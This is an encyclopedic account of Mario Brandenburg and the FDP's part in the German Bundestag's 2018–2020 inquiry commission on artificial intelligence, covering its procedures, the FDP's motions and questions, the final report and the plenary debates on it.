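# Mario Brandenburg and the Bundestag's Inquiry Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

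## The inquiry commission and Brandenburg's place in it

Mario Brandenburg, born in 1983 in Bad Bergzabern in the Palatinate, is a German politician of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP). He sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025, and took part for the FDP in its inquiry commission on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2020. From 2022 to 2024 he was parliamentary state secretary in the federal research ministry. Rise of AI's *Mario Brandenburg*, a profile from a Berlin AI conference, lists a master's degree in business informatics and the years 2009 to 2017 at SAP, Europe's largest software company, where he started as a working student and became a cloud integration architect and consultant. In a party interview from his first weeks in parliament, *Mario Brandenburg ist ein Experte im Politikfeld Digitalisierung* (2017), he said that he had never planned to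 go into politics and had joined his municipal council on his own initiative. Asked what he wanted to change in the country, he first named the "German Angst" about digitalisation.

### What an inquiry commission can and cannot do

An inquiry commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a temporary body of the Bundestag in which members of parliament and outside experts study a broad subject and recommend action. Parliament created these commissions in 1969 to get outside help with difficult and wide-ranging questions, according to the Bundestag's handbook chapter *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014). Their legal basis is § 56 of the rules of procedure. The Bundestag's *GO-BT* contains § 56 and the rulings on it that the committee responsible for the rules has made.

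The Bundestag may set up an inquiry commission, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand one. The motion must state the commission's task. The parliamentary groups (Fraktionen, each made up of the members of one party or of allied parties) agree on the members, and the President of the Bundestag appoints the experts. Experts have the same legal standing in the commission as members of parliament, so an expert nominated by the FDP did not speak for the party and could disagree with it.

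An inquiry commission can only advise. It cannot pass a law, and under a ruling of 2000 the Bundestag cannot refer a bill to it for joint deliberation. It may send an opinion on a bill to the committee in charge, but this has only the weight of expert advice and the committee need not adopt it. The committee on the rules insisted in 1994 that a commission's job is to prepare existing knowledge for parliament's decisions, not to act as a research institute. Its report should be understandable without other papers and give reasons that readers can follow for each recommendation.

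A standing committee, by contrast, consists only of members of parliament. It considers the bills and motions that the plenary sends to it and recommends whether to accept or reject each one. Brandenburg did this work too, as one of the rapporteurs when the Bundestag's research committee considered a motion for a central "AI campus". The committee recommended rejecting the motion, with only the right-wing AfD in favour of it. An inquiry commission has no bills or motions to consider. It submits a report, and others must then turn its recommendations into bills or budget items. Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat on the AI commission, said its recommendations were addressed to the Bundestag itself, the federal government and the states.

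On the day parliament founded the commission, some members doubted that its advice would have much effect (Bundestag, 2018). Mario Mieruch, a member without a parliamentary group, said that five years after an earlier inquiry commission on the internet and digital society had ended, its experts were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. Petra Sitte of The Left supported the new commission but feared that its results might go unused.

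### How the Bundestag set it up

The governing coalition initiated the commission. On 7 and 8 May 2018 the executive boards of its two groups, the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU and the Social Democratic SPD, agreed to introduce a motion in June and seek a vote before the summer recess. The CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018) contains the text of the decision, with a long list of questions for the commission on topics including data protection, co-determination at work, basic research and the transfer of results to small firms. One question is whether there are areas of life in which using AI is ethically indefensible or ethically required. Another is how to hold a "balanced" debate that emphasizes the opportunities in particular, though that emphasis seems at odds with the usual meaning of balance.

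The commission's mandate widened between May and June. In May, its title referred to AI's "societal responsibility and economic potential". By the time the motion reached the plenary as paper 19/2978, the title referred to "economic, social and ecological" potential. Anna Christmann of the Greens praised the wider mandate as the result of good talks across the parliamentary groups, and her colleague Dieter Janecek thanked the coalition for taking up Green ideas.

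The CDU/CSU and the SPD signed the motion, as did the FDP and The Left from the opposition. The AfD did not sign, and its speaker Marc Jongen complained that nobody had asked his group to. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU replied that every group had been asked. The Greens did not sign either, but announced that they would vote in favour. Brandenburg spoke for the FDP and promised its support.

The Greens objected that the commission was not open enough. Christmann said it was wrong for it to meet behind closed doors when the aim was a debate with the whole of society, and she regretted that the mandate did not say how citizens could take part. Janecek cited France as a model, saying its government had discussed AI with citizens at more than 200 local events. The Green amendment, paper 19/3016, evidently sought public sittings and a written commitment to citizen participation.

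On 28 June 2018, the Bundestag voted first on the amendment, which failed. The Left, the Greens and the AfD supported it, although The Left had signed the original motion. When the presiding vice-president read out the three groups, a Green member called out that one FDP member had also voted in favour, and the vice-president added that vote. The minutes do not name the FDP member. All groups then voted for the motion itself.

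Another objection was about timing, because the government was about to publish its own AI strategy. Sören Bartol of the SPD raised the point himself and answered that the country needed a debate across society about such a disruptive technology. Christmann warned against using the commission as cover for delay. Schipanski assured her that work on the coalition's AI projects would continue in parallel, and he expected the strategy to feed into the commission's deliberations. The commission therefore spent two years studying questions on which the government was already acting.

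The SPD-Fraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018) reports that the commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the President of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Schäuble, present. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD took the chair. In the founding debate, she had said she liked inquiry commissions because their members argue from evidence and work towards agreement across the parliamentary groups.

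### From draft text to report

The commission had 38 members. According to the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), 19 were members of parliament and 19 were experts. This was large by the standard of § 56, under which a commission should have no more than nine members besides those the parliamentary groups send from their own ranks.

Six project groups did most of the detailed work, in two phases. The groups on the economy, the state and health went first, followed by those on work, mobility and media. The first three groups were reporting to the full commission by the spring of 2019, and their reports open the agenda for 1 April in the Bundestag's *Die 9. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019).

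Sittings of the full commission were partly public, and the public part could be short. According to the Bundestag's *Die 11. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the philosopher Judith Simon was to speak publicly on justice and non-discrimination for about ten minutes on 3 June 2019, and members would then question her in private. Four talks on data followed the same format. About 45 minutes of the two and three quarter hours on the agenda were open to the public. The commission heard the project groups in private, and its decision on how to define "artificial intelligence" was also a closed item.

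In February 2020, however, the commission set aside about two hours of a two-and-a-half-hour sitting for public talks on bias, the control of algorithms and risk classes, which are categories of AI system with stricter duties for higher-risk systems. The speakers listed in the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 18. Sitzung* (2020) included people from the digital industry association Bitkom, the watchdog AlgorithmWatch and the federation of consumer organisations. The commission also allowed some of the public participation that the Greens had failed to write into its mandate. Its agenda in June 2019 included a decision on commissioning an expert study with public involvement, and in September 2020 it presented its work in a live broadcast where viewers could submit questions online.

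A recommendation usually started in a project group, which worked on the text for its field and reported to the full commission. The lead members (Obleute, singular Obmann) coordinate their parliamentary groups' work and meet with the chair to prepare the sittings. Under a 1999 ruling, their agreements become binding only after a formal decision by the whole commission, and they must explain them to the politicians and experts on their own side before that decision.

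Text that the full commission adopted went into the report as the commission's own. A member who held a different or additional view could write a separate statement (Sondervotum). Under a 1998 ruling, every commission member has this right, including those who sit only as advisers. The statement becomes part of the report and must follow the same rules of parliamentary language as any other Bundestag paper. Members could write one and still approve the report as a whole.

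The project group on work, education and research had from October 2019 to June 2020 to do its work. The group called this too short for so large a subject in its summary of preliminary findings, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020). It had only begun to discuss the future of social security and suggested that another body take up the topic after the commission finished.

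### The FDP's team

Each of the six parliamentary groups in the Bundestag chaired one project group. For the FDP, Daniela Kluckert, a member of parliament, chaired the group on mobility, which also covered energy, logistics and the environment. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists the following chairs and FDP seats as of 12 June 2020.

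| Project group | Chair | FDP seat | FDP deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Economy | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Aljoscha Burchardt (expert) | Mario Brandenburg |
| 2. State | Anke Domscheit-Berg (The Left) | Carl-Julius Cronenberg | Manuel Höferlin |
| 3. Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Andrea Martin (expert) | Daniela Kluckert |
| 4. Work, education, research | René Röspel (SPD) | Andrea Martin (expert) | Carl-Julius Cronenberg |
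| 5. Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Daniela Kluckert | Manuel Höferlin |
| 6. Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Aljoscha Burchardt (expert) | Mario Brandenburg |

Two of the commission's 19 experts, Burchardt and Martin, were the FDP's. Burchardt was a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and is identified as such in Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019), a panel discussion printed in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The FDP politicians on the list were Brandenburg, Kluckert, Carl-Julius Cronenberg and Manuel Höferlin. The list has about forty members of parliament for 19 parliamentary seats, so it evidently includes stand-ins, and it does not show which of the four held full seats.

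Brandenburg was a deputy in the project groups on the economy and the media, where Burchardt held the full seat. He had no full seat in any project group, at least in June 2020. The FDP had only one of the 13 full seats in each group, against five for the CDU/CSU and three for the SPD. A membership list does not show how much of the drafting a deputy did.

It is uncertain whether Brandenburg was also the FDP's lead member, or Obmann. Schröder and Röspel, in a selection from the report for trade union readers, give Röspel as the SPD's Obmann, but the project group list and the published agendas have no such entry for the FDP. The best indication is the programme of the public presentation on 28 September 2020, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020). Burchardt and Martin sat on panels about particular subjects, while one politician from each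 parliamentary group gave that group's summing-up, Röspel for the SPD and Brandenburg for the FDP. Speaking for the FDP at the close of the inquiry would fit the role of lead member, but it does not prove that he held the post.

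## What Brandenburg asked for while the inquiry ran

In the Bundestag debate that founded the inquiry, on 28 June 2018, Brandenburg said what he expected of it. That speech is his own, but the written questions and motions that followed were papers of the FDP parliamentary group. Although his name heads most of them, dozens of colleagues signed each one, and the printed texts don't show who drafted which sentence.

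### The speech of 28 June 2018

Brandenburg opened with Germany's exit from the football World Cup the day before. He said that winning in 2014 had not secured success in 2018, and that a successful industrial revolution would not guarantee a successful digital one. He would have liked more preparatory work before the commission started, because Canada, Finland, India, China and others already had national AI strategies and knew where they wanted to go.

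Brandenburg thought artificial intelligence had a "communication problem". Some people worried about data protection or losing their jobs, and some were hostile to technology in general. He wanted to show them concrete benefits, such as better medical diagnosis, fewer road casualties and faster administrative procedures. According to the Bundestag minutes, he said the country needed "an open debate to prove that fears of the future are superfluous". But an open debate might also find that some fears are justified, and Brandenburg himself gave a possible example later in the speech, when he said that autonomous weapons could become an unprecedented threat.

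Brandenburg described AI as a kind of "computer science 2.0", in which developers no longer necessarily know or understand how the system reaches its goal. The algorithm tries things out and learns patterns by repetition, much as a child does. He saw this as an opportunity that could advance the digital transformation. Petra Sitte of The Left, who spoke next, saw the same property as a problem and asked how society should deal with systems whose decision logic people can no longer readily follow.

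Brandenburg wanted parliament to set ethical guardrails in time, because otherwise the large technology companies would write the rules themselves. He thought their motives were probably honourable, but said a parliament could not leave the job to them. At the same time, he said the FDP did not want to regulate in anticipation of problems. If lawmakers had rushed to regulate after Carl Benz's first accident, he said, people might still be riding to hospital on horseback. He wanted researchers to have "regulatory sandboxes", an English term he used for controlled but only weakly regulated test environments.

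Early guardrails and late regulation are compatible if the guardrails are principles and binding law comes after the testing, though Brandenburg did not spell this out. He named freedom, justice and the right to privacy as the European values that belonged at the centre of AI development, without saying how to enforce them.

Brandenburg argued that Germany should compete on quality. As a former software developer, he had seen different standards for software on the two sides of the Atlantic, and he wanted "high-quality AI made in Germany". He also complained that the country had stopped dreaming. In the 1960s, he said, people had talked of cities on the moon or under water. He warned that if Germans and Europeans did not develop a utopia of their own, the utopians of Silicon Valley and China would decide how their children lived. At work, he wanted algorithms to complement people, not replace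 them.

### Thirty-four questions to the government

The FDP group dated its first written question on the subject to the same day. A written question (Kleine Anfrage) is a list of questions from a parliamentary group that the government must answer in writing. Brandenburg was the first signatory of this one, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Rahmenbedingungen der technologischen Disruption für den gesellschaftlichen Alltag* (2018), which has 34 numbered items, many with several parts. In the preamble, the group called AI "the great unknown of our time" and argued that politicians had overlooked the extent to which weaker forms of it, such as web search and voice assistants, had already entered daily life.

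Many of the group's questions concerned ordinary policy, such as which ministry was in charge of AI, how many professorships in the field existed, and how publicly funded research could compete with the salaries that American companies paid. The group also asked how the government would involve politicians, scientists and civil society in a research culture that created confidence in AI, and who would have the final say if the police used algorithms.

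The group's questions about data were more pointed than anything in the speech. It asked whether German law's distinction between personal and non-personal data was fine enough to control machine learning on DNA information or brain waves. It also asked whether the government planned guidelines for organisations outside Germany that analyse the data of German citizens and companies. In one of two further questions on bias, it asked how the government would detect and correct wrong decisions caused by programming errors or skewed information, so that the people affected could be rehabilitated quickly.

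The group asked whether a possible ban on autonomous weapons should cover only lethal weapons or also those that severely injure people, and whether defensive systems such as missile defence should remain legal. It also asked what a treaty could look like when most components of such weapons also have civilian uses. The group took no side on a ban in these questions, and in one it asked what added value autonomous weapons might have under an international ethical standard.

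Some questions were about a much more distant future. The preamble refers to the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the long-term development of AI, and to *Life 3.0*, a book by its co-founder Max Tegmark. In Question 31, on a central problem of AI safety, the group cited DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and asked how the government would ensure that AI keeps "our" goals while it constantly improves itself and perhaps discovers contradictions in them. AlphaGo was a weak example, since it became better at Go while its goal of winning stayed the same. The question was a serious one for a parliamentary paper of 2018, but the group also asked whether an AI could hold a nationality, whether health insurers would pay for sex robots and whether the government would support AI in settling other planets. The list covers so much that it is hard to tell what mattered most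 to the group.

The group also asked whether the government favoured handing strenuous and routine work to robots, and how far robots could completely replace people in it. By asking this, the group treated replacing people as a possible aim on the same day that Brandenburg had rejected it in his plenary speech, though it did not demand it.

The preamble includes a demand that the government make sure developers consider fairness, data protection law, transparency, and legal and social responsibility from the start.

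### The motion on the government's AI strategy

Four months later the group moved from asking questions to making demands. It submitted a motion (Antrag), a proposal that the Bundestag adopt a position or call on the government to act. In *Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz erfolgsorientiert ausrichten*, Brandenburg, Sattelberger and colleagues (2018) reused parts of the summer's preamble but took a more sober tone. They wrote that even the most advanced AI systems had far narrower cognitive abilities than people, and that developers needed much patience to get them to do simple tasks. They also replaced "fairness" with "data quality" in the list of things for developers to consider.

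The group argued that nobody in the federal government was clearly in charge of AI. The chancellery and at least three ministries shared responsibility for it, alongside a digital council and a data ethics commission. France, by contrast, had put the mathematician Cédric Villani in charge of its strategy and committed 1.5 billion euros. The motion does not mention the inquiry commission, which had begun work six weeks earlier.

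Most of the thirteen demands concerned competitiveness. The group wanted precise targets for catching up with the United States and China in the medium term. It wanted progress towards these targets measured using a method based on a proposal from the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It also called for more professors and doctoral students, easier access to patents for researchers and small firms, and public funds to mobilise venture capital.

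On regulation, the group's concrete proposal was a version of Brandenburg's free spaces: state-funded laboratories where small and medium-sized companies could experiment with AI cheaply and under few rules. On data, it asked for better conditions for data pools, with priority for data quality and for "data-poor AI", meaning systems that need little data. To strengthen trust and acceptance, it wanted a public information campaign about the opportunities of AI. Such a campaign fits Brandenburg's view that AI had a communication problem, but it would do little for someone with a well-founded worry about bias or surveillance. By April 2021, the group was calling for people to acquire a basic understanding of technology. The Bundestag's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021) outlines the motion containing this demand, which Brandenburg also led.

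The final demand was for a digital ministry to take over all these responsibilities. The FDP repeated it in a December flyer, *6 Punkte für Zukunftschancen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), which also called for data sovereignty and for AI decisions to be understandable as far as possible.

None of the thirteen demands dealt with discrimination, liability or weapons, all of which the group had raised in the summer. The group also did not follow its own advice on precision, as it named no sum of money, number of professorships or date.

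### Why the other groups turned it down

The motion was soon out of date. The Bundestag printed it on 8 November 2018, and a week later the government adopted its AI strategy at a retreat in Potsdam, as the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) reports. The research committee considered the motion on 12 December together with motions from the AfD and the Greens, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019) records the discussion. Brandenburg was one of the six rapporteurs, but the report attributes arguments only to parliamentary groups, so the FDP's arguments there may or may not be his.

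By then the strategy was finished, and the FDP group argued that it read like a jumble of papers from different ministries and lacked the key performance indicators (measurable signs of success) that would let the government correct its course. The group also asked why Germany had not analysed its strengths and weaknesses, as Finland had, and why it had produced a static 50-page paper when France had a person whom people could approach.

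The CDU/CSU replied that the FDP had taken many points from the government's strategy, and that the strategy went further anyway. The first claim is doubtful, because the motion appeared before the strategy and could have drawn only on the outline the government published in July. The second is better supported, since the strategy promised 100 additional professorships and three billion euros by 2025, while the FDP had asked for more of both without specifying amounts.

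The SPD objected, correctly, that the motion did not contain the words "further training" and "qualification", although the FDP had asked about lifelong learning in the summer. The Social Democrats also suspected that the FDP cared more about cutting bureaucracy than about preparing citizens for AI, and they argued that dividing responsibility among ministries created synergies. They partly agreed with the FDP on measurement. They called the idea legitimate but said it would apply to all research, and they questioned whether anyone wanted that.

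The Left rejected the motion too. It disliked the race for leadership that it saw in all national AI strategies and preferred cooperation on global problems. The Greens supported the call for stronger research but found parts of the text too imprecise, such as the warning against extra bureaucracy and opaque structures. The AfD considered the motion mostly sensible but partly outdated.

Only the FDP voted for its motion. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and The Left voted against it, the Greens and the AfD abstained, and the committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The committees on the interior, the economy and the digital agenda had voted the same way that day. The FDP abstained on the Green motion, saying that it agreed with much of the text but that the Greens gave the state too large a role in developing AI.

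### Following up on the strategy

The group kept pressing the government with written questions. Thomas Sattelberger led one on the planned Franco-German AI centre, with Brandenburg as second signatory, and the government replied at the end of November 2018 (Bundesregierung, *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2018). Brandenburg led another on what the strategy had achieved after a year. The group complained that the government had released only 500 million of the three billion euros for the period to 2022 and had spread the money across twelve ministries. It considered German research very good but thought it produced too few start-ups.

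The group first asked whether the government now had indicators of success. The Bundesregierung's January 2020 reply, *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), lists none. The government planned to develop the strategy further that year, starting with a review of measures and results. It defended the spread across ministries by saying that AI has uses in many fields, and pointed to about 508 million euros in further spending and commitments in the 2020 budget. It had no figures on whether the share of AI start-ups emerging from research had grown, so it could neither confirm nor refute the group's complaint.

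The group also asked about press reports of a federal institute that would classify and certify AI, and of an "AI TÜV", named after Germany's technical inspection bodies. The FDP asked what the institute and the AI TÜV would do, without supporting or opposing them. The government said it was not planning such an institute and had no concrete plans for an inspection body for algorithms.

In another answer, relevant to the group's next motion, the government said it was testing AI in the administration through individual pilot projects. The finance ministry had about ten million euros for trials in budgeting from 2019 to 2022, and customs was introducing a system to analyse reports of suspected money laundering. The government considered digital transformation a precondition for using AI, not a result of it.

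### The motion on AI in public administration

On 8 September 2020, seven weeks before the date of the commission's final report, the FDP group proposed a separate AI strategy for the public administration. Frank Sitta was the first signatory, followed by Brandenburg and Manuel Höferlin. In *Verwaltung und Behörden zu starken Dienstleistern machen*, Sitta, Brandenburg and colleagues (2020) argued that AI was spreading through private business while the German administration stood still. They wrote that the government's AI strategy treated the subject superficially, as one point among many. They also reversed the government's order of steps, arguing that progress in AI could give the administration's digital transformation the direction it lacked.

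The group suggested that voice assistants could answer routine calls to public offices, explain deadlines, manage appointments and put difficult cases through to the responsible official. Websites could adapt to what a visitor needed. The group saw even more potential in internal administrative work, where software that reads text could sort, check, forward and file applications, in several languages if necessary. Officials would then have more time for the substance of their cases.

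The group gave safeguards more space than in 2018. It rejected mass surveillance and warned that some countries were using AI to make citizens transparent to the state. It wanted authorities to build data protection, control over one's own information and human rights into their systems from the start. It also feared "AI islands", where each authority develops its own system for much the same purpose, because they would make legal and ethical checks far more complicated. It therefore asked for common standards, certificates and quality controls to build trust. This was a more substantial answer to public doubts than the information campaign of 2018.

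The FDP group identified a gap in the regulation of systems that only advise an official. German administrative law has a provision on fully automated decisions in cases where the authority has no discretion, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also concerns fully automated decisions. Neither covers advisory systems, so no rules ensured their quality and transparency or prevented them from discriminating. The group asked the government to examine targeted changes to both laws. In the same list, it called for regulatory free spaces where public authorities could run trials under looser rules.

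A further proposal went well beyond Brandenburg's 2018 formula, "assist yes, substitute no". It asked the government to examine whether officials drafting new administrative rules should have to check that the rules do not hinder digitalisation and that they allow for automation. Rules should reserve a task exclusively for people only where legal or practical reasons made this unavoidable. This reversed the burden of proof in Brandenburg's formula, because keeping a task for people would now need a justification. The group did, however, want authorities to retrain their staff and ask for their suggestions on reorganising work.

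Under German federalism, most public data sat in unconnected stores with different formats. The group wanted common standards so that authorities could combine the data where data protection law allowed. It also wanted authorities to receive staff and money to anonymise personal records, and guidance on producing synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. It called on the government to publish administrative data in machine-readable form, unless this would identify people, reveal business secrets or endanger security.

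Companies would benefit from the open data, and the group also linked competitiveness to public purchasing. Few authorities had the expertise to build AI systems, so most would have to buy them. Small technology firms complained that confusing procurement procedures kept them from selling one product to many offices. The FDP proposed more uniform procedures and a purchasing guide modelled on one from the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. It also repeated its call for a digital ministry, and this time asked the government to examine whether the other ministries should give up control of their own IT.

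## The final report: what the FDP supported and where it differed

At the public presentation on 28 September 2020, Brandenburg had about five minutes to sum up for the FDP, as he shared a quarter of an hour on the Bundestag programme with Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU and Petra Sitte of The Left. A photograph in the picture database of the Bundestag (2020) shows him on the panel, but neither source records what he said. His speech in the plenary debate of 5 November, eight days after the report appeared, is much better evidence of his view of the report.

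### The report

The final report is about 800 pages long. Its core is a general part on subjects that concern every field, including data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics and research, followed by one part from each of the six project groups. Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, 71 separate statements and six replies to them. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU, the commission's deputy chair, put the jointly negotiated text at 500 pages and the separate statements at more than 90.

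The commission decided not to define artificial intelligence. The term drew repeated criticism because it can trigger exaggerated expectations and fears, according to the Bundestag's official English summary (2020). The commission instead explained the term and concentrated on learning systems, which people configure at the start but which then adjust how they work by training on data. It thought machines were very unlikely to come close to human abilities in the short or medium term. This focus left little room for the FDP group's 2018 question about how an AI that constantly improves itself would keep its goals.

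### What the commission agreed on

The commission's guiding idea was "human-centred AI", meaning that applications should serve people's well-being and dignity and preserve their control over their own lives. Members saw trust as key to both public acceptance and economic success, so they could present protecting citizens as good for business.

On regulation, the commission wanted to build on existing law. Where a use of AI creates additional risks, it recommended extending the relevant sector's rules and having them enforced mainly by authorities that already know the sector. In recommendations that Schröder and Röspel reprint, it warned against placing AI under blanket suspicion and wanted special requirements only for high-risk applications. It wanted transparency requirements to depend on how critical a system was in its particular use. The commission also wanted a common EU strategy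 on risk, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

It saw no urgent need for new liability rules, but it wanted the federal government to work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The FDP group had taken no position on such a ban in its written question of 2018.

The commission recommended building trust by giving anyone affected by an AI-based decision enough information to question it. It also recommended that public authorities regularly check these decisions for discrimination where fundamental rights are at stake, such as in access to social benefits. The checks should cover both the system's result and the official's final decision. Like the FDP in 2018, the commission favoured information campaigns, but according to the Bundestag summary, it wanted them alongside protective mechanisms and requirements.

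The report also covers systems that only advise an official, the legal gap the FDP group had pointed out in September. Under the German constitution, the state needs a statutory basis for actions that burden citizens. A recommendation that officials can and do ignore is hardly a burden. But if officials nearly always follow the software, the recommendation itself starts to burden the person affected, and parliament may have to regulate it. In this passage, which Schröder and Röspel include in their selection, the commission concluded that the need for a new law depends on how officials behave in practice. It therefore called for research, whereas the FDP had asked the government to examine specific changes to the law.

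The commission wanted to make more data available without weakening data protection. According to the Bundestag summary, it proposed voluntary sharing between companies, trusted intermediaries, common standards and better laws on open data. In health care, it wanted people to be able to release their data in stages and withdraw their consent. The commission wanted to preserve the balance between data protection and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and to clear up legal uncertainty through codes of conduct and certification. It recommended that lawmakers evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years and, if necessary, replace them with binding rules. It also suggested examining whether deliberately linking anonymised data back to individuals should be a crime.

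Its economic recommendations included more funding for start-ups in their growth phase and faster, simpler procedures for awarding them public contracts. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes and "AI moonshot projects", ambitious projects that would benefit society but that the market does not yet reward. It further proposed a system of goals and monitoring to support a central AI control structure with the power to issue instructions. The FDP group had asked for something similar in its 2018 motion. For the workplace, the commission recommended updating employees' co-determination rights and making sure that people, not machines, continue to decide personnel matters.

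### Brandenburg's speech of 5 November 2020

Brandenburg greeted the President, his colleagues and the "dear artificial intelligences out there". According to the Bundestag minutes, he said the two years of meetings had not always been fun. He alluded to the American presidential election, where votes were still being counted, and said that compromise and consensus were values in themselves in a democracy. Members of every group except the AfD applauded.

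He told the coalition that it was now up to them to read the more than 230 proposals and start carrying them out. He said the FDP would take over in a digital ministry at the end of the following year, "and then the thing will run". René Röspel of the SPD called out that this was a good joke.

Brandenburg said the FDP group "of course" supported the report. In the part on the economy, the FDP had pressed for more room for manoeuvre and better financing for start-ups, and for freedom of research through regulatory free spaces. He called the health group's work "a really great report" and saw much good in the part on mobility.

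Regulatory free spaces had support beyond the FDP. According to the Bundestag summary, the business, mobility and health groups all considered them effective. Falko Mohrs of the SPD praised them in the same debate but insisted that trials have a clearly defined purpose and not be used to set aside every inconvenient rule. Brandenburg did not say what limits he would set.

He would have liked more optimism about the future and more technology neutrality, the principle that rules should address uses and effects without favouring or burdening one technology. He complained of repeated attempts to "outsource" social problems and political wishes to a technology. He said this might be politically understandable but was technically wrong. AI, he said, was a tool and could not suddenly solve problems humanity had built up over thousands of years.

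On this last point the commission agreed with him. In its summary, it describes AI systems as powerful but "ultimately just a tool" and says that parliament and the government must still find political solutions to society's problems. It also recommends the targeted use of AI to reduce discrimination, make opportunities more equal and improve working conditions. Brandenburg may have had this sort of passage in mind, though he gave no example. Members disagreed about how far to tie AI to political aims. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) reports that a minority in the business group, where Brandenburg was a deputy, wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good.

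Brandenburg ended self-critically, saying the commission had missed a chance at its founding because its report was designed as a handout for parliament and not for the public. He said members had discussed high tech for two years and produced "800 pages of low tech, namely paper", and joked that if he were an AI, he could not even read it. He thought they should have worked harder to explain the science to the public and that more participation would have been good. If he could set up such a commission again, he said, he would aim for more effect outside parliament and a more up-to-date format.

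Only one member of the FDP group supported the Green amendment on citizen participation in June 2018. The commission did not open an online platform for citizens until spring 2020. In the November debate, Petra Sitte blamed the majorities on the commission for this delay and said it must never happen again. The Bundestag minutes record applause from The Left, some Greens and Brandenburg. He shared the Green criticism by then, and may already have done so in 2018.

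Brandenburg ended his speech by thanking the staff and the experts. He said he often wished he could replace half the participants in a discussion with experts, as an inquiry commission in effect does.

### Kluckert's speech

Daniela Kluckert, who had chaired the mobility group, spoke later for the FDP and was more combative. She praised the compromise and criticised The Left for refusing to support it after the other groups had taken up many of its demands. She said the AfD supported the report but had not written a line or taken part in a discussion in her project group.

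Kluckert wanted "more AI", more willingness to decide and less fear. She argued that technological progress had always driven society forward. Without printing, she said, farmers could not have risen in society and craftsmen could not have gained their freedom, and without more jobs women could not have left "hearth and home". These examples support a general case for progress but do not show which AI systems will help people or which rules would hinder those systems.

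She also said that people often raised ethical questions when they were really just too lazy to decide. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), ethics, law and the handling of data were an essential part of her own group's debates, which ended in joint recommendations.

Her most concrete proposal was for every federal ministry to choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them. This would create demand for AI companies' products and give the government practical experience. But requiring a fixed number of AI projects favours one technology over others, even where simpler software would work. That is hard to reconcile with the technology neutrality Brandenburg had called for in the same debate.

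### The FDP's separate statements

Brandenburg said the FDP had used separate statements sparingly. He saw no sense in spending two years seeking a compromise and then writing a treatise on how the FDP would have done everything much better. The group wrote them only where it disliked the general approach or where the text contradicted its views. His one example was "ex-ante regulation", rules that apply before a technology is in wide use or has caused harm.

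He gave no number, and the published totals do not show how many of the 71 statements the FDP's politicians or its two experts signed. The Bundestag summary names the signatories of three dissents, two from the CDU/CSU and one from The Left, and no one from the FDP is among them. All three concern chapters of the summary itself, and two also cover related chapters of the report, so the FDP may well have dissented elsewhere. It is unclear which passages the FDP's statements addressed, what they argued, and whether any of the six replies responded to them.

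The FDP supported the report as a whole but did not necessarily agree with every recommendation. For example, the report recommends a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies, and limits on the personal data that parties may use to target political advertising. Neither Brandenburg nor Kluckert mentioned these proposals in the debate.

### Risk classes or the context of use

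The sharpest dispute over regulation was about whether to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance. The Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body, had recommended a general scheme of this kind. In its summary, the inquiry commission calls the idea "controversial" among its members.

Under a general scheme, for example, lawmakers would classify software that ranks job applicants using common criteria, such as how badly an error could harm people. The class would determine the duties, perhaps accuracy tests or human supervision. Software that assesses loan applications might fall into the same class and carry the same duties. If rules followed the context of use instead, employment law would govern the recruitment software and banking supervisors would deal with the loan software, and their requirements could differ.

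The SPD argued for graded rules in a separate statement, which Elvan Korkmaz-Emre explained in the debate. She said lawmakers should first consider the risk an application posed to individuals and society, and only then define the requirements. An Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon, for example, called for different treatment. She also wanted lawmakers to avoid hasty rules and work out the right requirements gradually from evidence, for which they needed users of algorithmic systems to disclose that use. Röspel based the SPD's case on the precautionary principle, the idea that the state may act against a serious risk before harm is fully proven. Petra Sitte pointed out that risk-class models already existed for sensitive areas such as health care and finance, and thought the commission should have worked on the subject more intensively.

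According to Nadine Schön, the CDU/CSU group wanted regulation to focus on the specific context of use rather than make fine distinctions between risk classes. "Not every AI is the same," she said, and a great deal depended on where people used it. Sauer added that too much regulation could weaken competitiveness and innovation.

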